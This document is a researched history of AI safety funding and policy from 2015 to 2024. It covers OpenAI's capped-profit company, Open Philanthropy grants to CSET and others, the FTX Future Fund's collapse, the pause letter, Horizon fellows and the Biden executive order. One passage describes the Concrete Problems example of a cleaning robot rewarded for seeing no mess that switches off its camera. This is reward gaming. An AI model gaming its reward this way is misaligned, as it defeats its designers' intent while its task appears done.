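An extra team can occasionally make the race safer. If capability matters much more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own capability, then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, when μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 6, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 3.7% to 3.1%. In other cases, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. On this model, OpenAI made the race more dangerous by entering it, and would have made it safer by keeping its promise to drop out.

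### Whether a well-meaning lab helps

The model treats every team as equally willing to take risks, and OpenAI's founders would have said that they were different. But in the model, one team's caution reduces the danger only slightly. With μ at 1, if two teams keep their safety at 1/2 and a third insists on complete safety, the careful team wins only one race in 24 because its precautions slow it down so much. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 48%, assuming the other two don't respond by taking more risks.

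A careful lab can do more good by making safety easier for everyone. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an early version of the now-standard method of training systems on people's judgements. The model also leaves out the founders' greatest fear, that a monopoly could give one company control over everybody else. In the model, a monopoly carries no risk because a single team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety.

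The case against OpenAI is that it sped up AI progress, leaving less time to work out how to make AI safe. An early sign came in July 2017, when Sutskever proudly told Musk that DeepMind, which Google owned, had used one of OpenAI's algorithms. OpenAI's open research was helping Google, the company it existed to counter. Karpathy warned in January 2018 that a lab that published everything but couldn't seriously compete might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a far larger scale. Musk also treated AI development as a race. He wanted the lab to feel "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within months.

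Before 2019, OpenAI probably had little effect, good or bad, because it was small. Google would have built large systems without it. The good and harm OpenAI might do would both grow with its budget.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without running it. The charity controlled the general partner. Investors and employees became limited partners and signed agreements accepting that the Charter came before their financial interests. Most of the staff, about 100 people, moved to the new company.

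The charity's board governed the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman became chief executive and took no shares, according to Semafor.

The partnership also limited how much anyone could earn. OpenAI announced that first-round investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above that would go to the charity. If a $10 million investment returned $3 billion, for example, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get $2 billion.

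The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) pointed out in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that a 100-fold return is about what an early investor makes on an extremely successful start-up. The cap therefore made no difference to most outcomes that investors could realistically expect. OpenAI later argued that the cap removed the incentive to make unlimited money and perhaps release something catastrophically dangerous along the way. That is true only for investors who have reached the cap. An investor who has made five times their money has the same reasons to want more as a shareholder in any other company.

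Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman apparently said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple. Lower caps would send much more to the charity. On a $1 billion investment, a 100-fold cap lets the investor receive up to $100 billion, while a ninefold cap allows up to $9 billion.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the 100-fold cap didn't apply to Microsoft because it wasn't part of the first round, and that it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI could choose what to license and would refuse any deal that went against its mission.

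In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote its cloud services. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. At list prices, the discount was worth more than everything Musk gave to OpenAI. Microsoft's 2019 investment was more than seven times all the donations OpenAI ever raised. It matched the sum the founders had announced in 2015, but it came from a company that expected a return.

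According to its tax filings, the charity's expenses fell from about $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. They fell because OpenAI had moved salaries and computing bills to the partnership, not because it was spending less on AI. Unlike a charity, the partnership did not have to publish its accounts. The charity kept the right to govern the company, and in 2023 its board used that right to dismiss Altman, who returned a few days later.

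### Did cost force the change?

OpenAI said that it needed billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit, and the figures support this. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs, excluding computing, at about $250 million, nearly twice what donors gave OpenAI in its whole history. In January 2018 Brockman reported that rich people were willing to donate but far more willing to invest. By the end of that year Musk thought that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions every year.

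OpenAI still had plenty of time to raise money when it started its capped-profit company. Three months earlier, in December 2018, Altman had told Musk that it had enough for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively. Donors might also have given more. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the other founders, noted in September 2017 that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman also told her that Karnofsky disliked the idea of a for-profit and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a charity. Altman mentioned $100 million, but this account is second-hand and Karnofsky had not made a firm offer. Even that amount would not have paid for the hardware Sutskever wanted. Karnofsky was still on the board when the capped-profit company began.

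Pay mattered too. Brockman wrote in 2018 that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over compensation, and a charity has no shares to offer. He and Sutskever had also admitted in their letter of September 2017 that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their decisions. They regretted this, but it means the price of computers was not the founders' only consideration.

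The cost of computing made it very unlikely that a charity living on donations could keep up with Google, but OpenAI did not have to try. It could have worked on safety with smaller systems or tested other companies' systems, and donors could have paid for that indefinitely. Its founders thought such a lab would have no say over how AGI turned out, and Open Philanthropy had made much the same argument when it gave OpenAI $30 million. They may have been right, but OpenAI needed investors because of both this judgement and the cost of computing.

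## Grantmakers build a research field and a policy workforce, 2015 to 2022

OpenAI was an unusual recipient for Open Philanthropy, which gave most of its AI money to people who had no plans to build a leading AI system. Open Philanthropy's AI grants totalled about $330 million by 2023, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of private giving to prevent catastrophes from AI. The grants funded courses, fellowships, conferences, university research and new organisations. Campos runs an AI safety nonprofit, so the history is partly an insider's account, but critics of these donors agree that their money mattered a great deal.

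### How Open Philanthropy chose AI

Karnofsky made the public case for funding work on AI in 2016, using the grantmaker's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020, defines transformative AI as software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Software short of AGI could qualify, for example if the United States and Russia handed key parts of nuclear command to fairly limited programs and those programs caused a nuclear war.

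AI also did well on neglectedness. Even in 2020, Open Philanthropy thought relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI. It found this understandable, since the problem was speculative, was further off than most organisations planned for, and might be intractable until later. But if the last reason was correct, other funders were right to neglect the problem.

Tractability was the hardest criterion to meet, especially in policy, because Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether reaching a goal would help or hurt. It calls this problem sign uncertainty. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to make AI safe.

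It illustrates the effect of possible harm with a $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of social benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm reduces the expected benefit to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one per $50,000, even though the grant is twice as likely to help as to harm. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected benefit would be zero.

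Open Philanthropy was unsure whether particular policies would help or do harm, so it put much of its governance money into research on which goals were worth pursuing, training for people who might work on them, and better advice for officials. It said it had no concrete list of policy goals because its views were still changing so much. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it only postponed the problem, because advisers eventually have to recommend something and their recommendations may be wrong.

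Its example of what a donor could hope for was a 1991 study, paid for by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the study, presented it to senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

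The foundations probably deserve less credit than this suggests. By Carter's own account, which Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when he met them. His study may have improved the law or brought it forward by a few months, and either would still have been an excellent use of a foundation's money.

### The Georgetown grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. It was the largest AI grant Open Philanthropy had made.

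The importance of CSET's subject was a strong reason to fund it. American officials would decide how the armed forces used AI and which countries could buy the chips to develop it, and bad decisions could start an arms race. Open Philanthropy considered great-power competition one of the issues most likely to matter for transformative AI.

CSET's subject was less neglected. Congress had created a national commission on AI and security the year before, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. But there was a shortage of people who understood both machine learning and government and had no commercial interest in AI. A grant could help reduce that shortage, though $55 million was a lot to spend on it.

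The case for tractability depended heavily on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so he knew many of the officials CSET hoped to advise. He had also worked at Bostrom's Oxford institute, and Helen Toner left Open Philanthropy to help him set up the center. As it had with OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was backing people from its own circle, whom it knew well but could not easily judge impartially.

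CSET soon had the kind of influence its funder wanted. Its researchers traced the supply chain for advanced chips and recommended limiting exports of chipmaking machines to China. Matheny and several colleagues went to work in the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $39 million that year. In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Officials had other advisers and their own reasons for acting, so it is hard to say how much CSET contributed.

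It is even harder to say whether the restrictions reduced the risk of catastrophe. They may have lowered it by slowing China, if China would have built powerful systems less carefully, or raised it by convincing China that it was in a race. By Open Philanthropy's own reasoning, CSET's influence was worth paying for only if the first effect was larger, and nobody has shown that it was.

### Smaller grants and careers

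The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of research by the political scientist Allan Dafoe on how states and companies might compete or cooperate over AI. Open Philanthropy gave about $300,000 for his work at Yale in 2017 and supported it again at Oxford in 2018 and 2020. GovAI then left the university to become an independent nonprofit, and in December 2021 Open Philanthropy gave it about $2.5 million. By then Dafoe had joined DeepMind. AI companies often hired people whom donors had paid to train as experts on those companies.

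Open Philanthropy lists 37 grants it made at least partly for AI governance between 2015 and 2020, 17 of them in 2020. Many went to established Washington institutions, such as the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security. Another paid WestExec, a consultancy that Antony Blinken co-founded before becoming secretary of state, to work on ways to gain high assurance that an AI system will behave as intended.

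Other grants went to scholarships and to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. This was a cheap way to influence government. A former scholarship holder may become an official, with more influence than an outside adviser who gets half an hour with one. The influence is hard to predict, because people change their views and move to other employers.

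In technical research, the new funders favoured a more hopeful view than MIRI's. Campos and Schiff describe a shift in 2015 and 2016 towards Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano, who expected AI to improve gradually and thought researchers could learn to make it safe by experimenting along the way. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used the example of a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase because going round would take longer. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. Researchers could study such failures in existing systems, without waiting for AGI.

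Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million in 2016 to help start a centre for such research at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. It also funded MIRI, so it still supported the older approach. Researchers would probably have turned to experiments anyway as neural networks improved, but Open Philanthropy could pay dozens of them to do so at once. Campos and Schiff think its large and sustained funding let it express its strategic preferences through many channels.

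### The rival programmes

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. The companies thought the first problems were that developers had no shared standards for good practice and that the public did not understand or trust AI. They funded the organisation, gave outsiders half the board seats, and invited charities and universities to join. The Partnership said it did not intend to lobby governments.

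In 2019 the Partnership's staff published a report on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It concluded that courts should not rely on such tools alone to decide who stays in jail before trial. The finding was serious, but it did not concern the founders' main products. Member companies did not have to do what their critics in the Partnership asked, and the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes.

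The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund began in January 2017 with $27 million, about half the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET. Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab were the main recipients. The donors thought the first problem was that engineers and companies were making choices that affected everyone, so they wanted lawyers, social scientists and the public to take part.

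The AI Now Institute opened at New York University in 2017 under Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, and Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google. They started with institutions already using automated systems on people who could not inspect or refuse them. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed gives two examples of the harm such systems can do. Hiring software trained on the CVs of mostly white, male Ivy League graduates may reject good candidates who don't resemble them, and police who rely on face recognition may arrest the wrong person.

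In 2017 AI Now urged agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using systems that outsiders could not examine. In 2018 it proposed requiring agencies to publish an assessment before buying such a system and to let outside researchers test it. Lawmakers could act on this proposal immediately, without agreeing on when AGI would arrive. But it did little about dangerous systems that companies did not release.

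Timnit Gebru thought the first problem was who employed the researchers. She helped lead Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when the company told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Google said she had resigned. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. One of its first projects used satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African neighbourhoods. DAIR wanted research to begin with the communities AI affects. Gebru has also drawn attention to the low pay and disturbing material that many people who label AI's training data face.

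These groups had less money than the AI safety field, but governments still listened to them. Campos and Schiff say that AI ethics has been unusually successful at attracting policymakers' attention for such a new subject, and that most government documents on AI strategy include large sections on it. Whittaker and two colleagues from AI Now became advisers to the Federal Trade Commission in 2021, the same year Matheny went to the White House. The strategy documents show that a community can influence what governments discuss without a billionaire's backing, although a section on ethics doesn't stop a police force from buying face recognition.

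### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was worth more than $20 billion when he opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year to AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term prospects. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million. To spend so quickly, it let more than 100 people choose grants on its behalf. FTX had also invested in Anthropic.

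Not all the recipients shared the funders' beliefs. Some were computer science professors who used the money to buy out a semester of teaching. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), a podcast interview with several critics of the field, Ahmed says these professors thought of the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff because of those promises. Grantees who had already received their money could not be sure of keeping it, because FTX's bankruptcy managers could try to recover it. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, eventually agreed to return about $27 million.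 In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, was in a poor position to replace him. Most of Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, lost nearly two-thirds of its market value in 2022. Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees to apply for support but paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it decided how much stricter to be about what it funded.

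Ahmed had asked her co-authors in 2022 why their study would still matter if the whole community dissolved within a year. She told Hendrix that the community instead became bigger than ever. This growth is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy and suddenly made AI's risks a subject of public debate. The field has also never had to manage without Open Philanthropy. The collapse badly hurt individual grantees, but it showed that the field could survive losing one of its two largest donors while the other kept funding it.

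The AI ethics groups spread their risk better. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund had five donors and DAIR had several, so neither depended entirely on one person's luck or honesty. But a donor who supplies only a small part of a budget can still damage the recipient's reputation. Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, resigned in 2019 after reporters revealed how much money he had accepted from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

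### The Ahmed study

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and three colleagues at Princeton started with the Future Fund's grants to find out who worked on AI safety and how their ideas spread. They examined the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge.

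One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use technology ethically. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discusses the future on the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The student realises only then that the same community has shaped these decisions and how companies, journalists and officials think about AI. This is a plausible route into the field, but the example is invented, so it doesn't show how many people take that route.

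Forums let people build on one another's research within days. Overthink quotes Ahmed as saying that much of this work never goes through peer review, because the researchers feel the problem is too urgent. Career advice then directs readers to jobs where they can act on what they have read.

Forecasts turn a disputed worry into a number that journalists and officials can quote. Ahmed also points to polling groups within the community, which ask the public whether AI will kill everyone and pass the results to the media. A forecast can be useful and honest, but if the forecasters have all read the same books and talked to one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

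Prizes let a funder choose the question and judge the answers. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The competition drew outsiders into a debate on the fund's terms, but an organisation that only wanted to spread its beliefs would be unlikely to pay people to challenge them.

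The study describes these channels well but cannot measure their effect, because Ahmed and colleagues can't learn from a close reading of the community's output what researchers and officials would have believed without the forums and the money. Starting from one donor's grants also makes the study less likely to include people who came to worry about AI on their own, so the field may look more tightly connected than it is. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth. AI ethics, for example, has its own conferences, foundations and fellowships, and may well pass on its beliefs in much the same way.

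The study also cannot show whether the community is right about AI. Readers have reason to check a forecast carefully if a philanthropist paid for it, but it may still be correct.

The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had often called such work too negative or too general, and the editors attributed this to computer scientists' dislike of criticism. They may be right, but authors who share a view of the industry are also less likely to notice weak points in one another's work, which is much the same problem the study warns of in AI safety.

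A small pilot in Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives more direct evidence on AI safety's standards. None of the ten alignment papers he checked cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding himself. He coded only alignment papers, so the pilot can't show whether they are worse than other AI research.

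### Must a new field depend on a few donors?

Defenders of these grantmakers reply that new fields usually begin with very few funders, because someone has to pay before there are departments, degrees or experienced reviewers, and public agencies are reluctant to go first. Campos and Schiff note that early AI safety donors had to back people without the usual credentials because no established programmes existed to award them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* concludes that, by working apart from academia, AI safety researchers escaped its baggage but perhaps gave up some of its strengths.

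John McCarthy popularised the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s while asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop. Ahmed tells this story on Overthink to show that "AI" was a marketing term from the start. It also supports the grantmakers' defenders, since Rockefeller's small grant helped start a field that later produced real results.

American AI research outgrew its first donor, but from the 1960s it relied heavily on one military agency, ARPA. It suffered badly when ARPA cut back its funding in the 1970s.

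The defenders' argument is strongest for 2015, when hardly anyone else would fund AI safety. By 2022 Open Philanthropy had been funding it for seven years and was still by far its largest funder, though it did try to bring in others. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe AI with Open Philanthropy's support, which gave university researchers another place to apply. The defenders see such programmes as how a field becomes less dependent on one donor. Ahmed sees this one as a way for the same community to push its ideas through slower, more traditional institutions that were not prepared for them.

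## Donor-funded groups in government, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT made AI a political issue in early 2023, when few people in government understood the technology well enough to write rules for it. Donors had spent years training people who did, and officials in Washington and London now wanted those people's help.

### The call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs could not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute also asked lawmakers to set up AI regulators, make developers liable for harm, and track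 "large pools of computational capability".

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signers included Stuart Russell, Musk, Tallinn and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The institute could easily afford a campaign, since Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

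The letter did not specify how to determine whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested using the total computation used in training, which most researchers considered a good proxy for power. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But it conceded that the new rules and institutions it wanted would take longer than six months to set up, so labs would have resumed training before most of them were in place.

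No leading lab announced a pause. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so a short pause might not have set it back much. The letter was more successful as publicity. In May the heads of all three labs signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This committed them to much less than a pause would have. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had recently received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, organised the statement.

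### Donor-paid advisers in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them in policy, and pays their salaries while they work in a government office or think tank. Fellows can stay for another year, and some get permanent jobs. Open Philanthropy began the programme in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

Most people in Washington first heard of Horizon from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators to lead work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before building advanced AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments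 and on two congressional committees important to AI law.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants particular policies. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme has no policy goals, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and does not direct anyone to a particular office. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said there that it valued ideological diversity, so the document is evidence of a preference rather than a test of belief.

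The placements show that fellows had access, but not that they changed anything. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had mostly worked on a law about computer chips. In the most important case, Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping to write the licensing plan. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, called the influence covert. That is too strong, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website. However, a voter who met one in a senator's office would have had no reason to look there.

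Congress has few technical experts of its own, and fellows reduce its dependence on company lobbyists. Zwetsloot said he hoped such programmes would eventually become unnecessary. Until Congress pays for its own experts, it has to use experts funded by outsiders or go without, and those funders can decide which kind of expertise is available for free.

New think tanks also appeared. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, linked most of them to effective altruism. She traced the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's money to Open Philanthropy through another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance, and had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch. The founders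 of these two think tanks had helped run effective altruist student groups, so they may have shared Moskovitz's worries without taking his money.

### How a reporting duty reached the White House

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Under section 4, any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) had to notify the government. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and how it protected the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need roughly three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as many operations.

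Computation is an attractive basis for a rule because developers plan it in advance, so a government can apply the rule before anyone knows what the finished system can do. In July 2023, three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose lead author was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of such a threshold. It also warned that better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous system with less computation, and that someone could take a published model from just below the threshold and train it further.

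The route from think tanks to the order is partly documented. In 2022 Jason Matheny became head of RAND, a large research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to people at the Omidyar Network. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed to Politico that Alstott had sent the email and said the proposal was not final.

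Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. A year later the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Cruz was hostile to the order and called its safety standards "woke". He also cited a second Politico report, from December 2023, that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. RAND described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

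The 10²⁶ threshold matches the one in the July paper and may have come from it, but anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models and exempt every existing one might have picked the same round number. The order also required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed similar checks the same month, almost certainly too late to have influenced the order. In January 2021, President Trump had already ordered the government to draft identity checks for foreign cloud customers.

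The White House was also interested in AI independently of RAND. In July 2023, seven companies had promised it that they would test their systems and share information about risks. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, who led Biden's AI strategy, describes a meeting that spring with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a donor-funded critic of the technology industry. Biden would probably have signed an order on AI without Open Philanthropy's grants, but its section 4 might have been quite different.

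Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Matheny could decide how to spend all of it. RAND said the money did not influence its recommendations. That is plausible, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked on these questions before the grants and RAND's yearly revenue exceeds $300 million. The grants more likely let people who already agreed with the funder do more work.

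Matheny had earlier brought Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown center into the White House, where he became Biden's special adviser on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it monthly. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, unlike with the Horizon fellows. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

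The order was much weaker than a licensing law, because companies only had to report and the government could not refuse permission based on what it learned. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that no known model had yet crossed the threshold. The use of compute thresholds spread anyway. The European Union put extra duties on models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and by mid-2025 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10²⁶ as a standard threshold for closer scrutiny.

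### Britain's summit and institute

Britain moved faster than the United States and spent more. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* against the race to build "God-like AI". His advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, the former Open Philanthropy adviser. The taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and a testing team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. Both organisations had received Open Philanthropy grants.

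Sunak held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test their new models before release. Sunak then turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The appointments and partnerships support this claim about who did the work, but they don't show that donors gave Sunak the idea. He met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei in May 2023 and afterwards spoke publicly of existential risk, so the companies may have influenced him at least as much. He also wanted Britain to be a leader in AI regulation. Donors had made his plan easier to carry out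 by funding people who knew how to test AI for dangerous abilities.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave it about $10 million, a small fraction of the British budget. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety* reports that the institute had a consortium of 200 outside members.

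The American institute soon faced questions about its links to donor-funded groups. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* quotes a letter in which the House Science Committee told NIST it was "concerned about how the AISI will fund outside organizations". RAND was one of the groups NIST planned to work with. The committee asked about RAND even though it had a fellow on its own staff from Horizon, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

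### Did future risks crowd out present harms?

Critics thought donors had pushed governments towards the wrong problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument. On this view, money, talent and attention are limited, so the more of them society devotes to speculative catastrophes, the less it has left to address the harms AI already causes, often to people with little power.

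Gebru and three co-authors made this case within days of the pause letter, which cited their paper on language models as evidence of AI's risks. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, thought Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. If so, passing a law about future systems would leave no chance to pass one about current harms.

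Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that the word "safety" draws attention to harms people can see. If a hiring program rejects someone for reasons closely related to race and gives no explanation, nothing has visibly gone wrong, and the applicant cannot prove discrimination. Biden's order required companies to share test results with the government, but not to explain decisions to the people affected. Deepak P. also thinks talk of safety changed the EU's AI Act, but his evidence is the wording of a press release, and the Act kept its rules on hiring and policing.

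The recipients replied that governments could deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that it had also supported work on misleading AI claims and the EU AI Act. RAND told Politico that analysts should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects, and the Georgetown center said some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Open Philanthropy said it funded many groups that did not particularly share its worries.

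The evidence from this period mostly contradicts the distraction argument, that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to everything else. Biden's order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential threats did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. But these experiments measured public opinion, and the results may not apply to senators, whose time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern.

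Vice President Kamala Harris sided with the critics in London on the first day of the summit. She suggested that when a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, the harm is existential for him. She also announced that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Open Society, would give more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Their priorities included protecting democracy and rights, helping workers and holding companies to account. The pledge was more than seven times the size of the 2017 Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, and about three-fifths of what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI in eight years.

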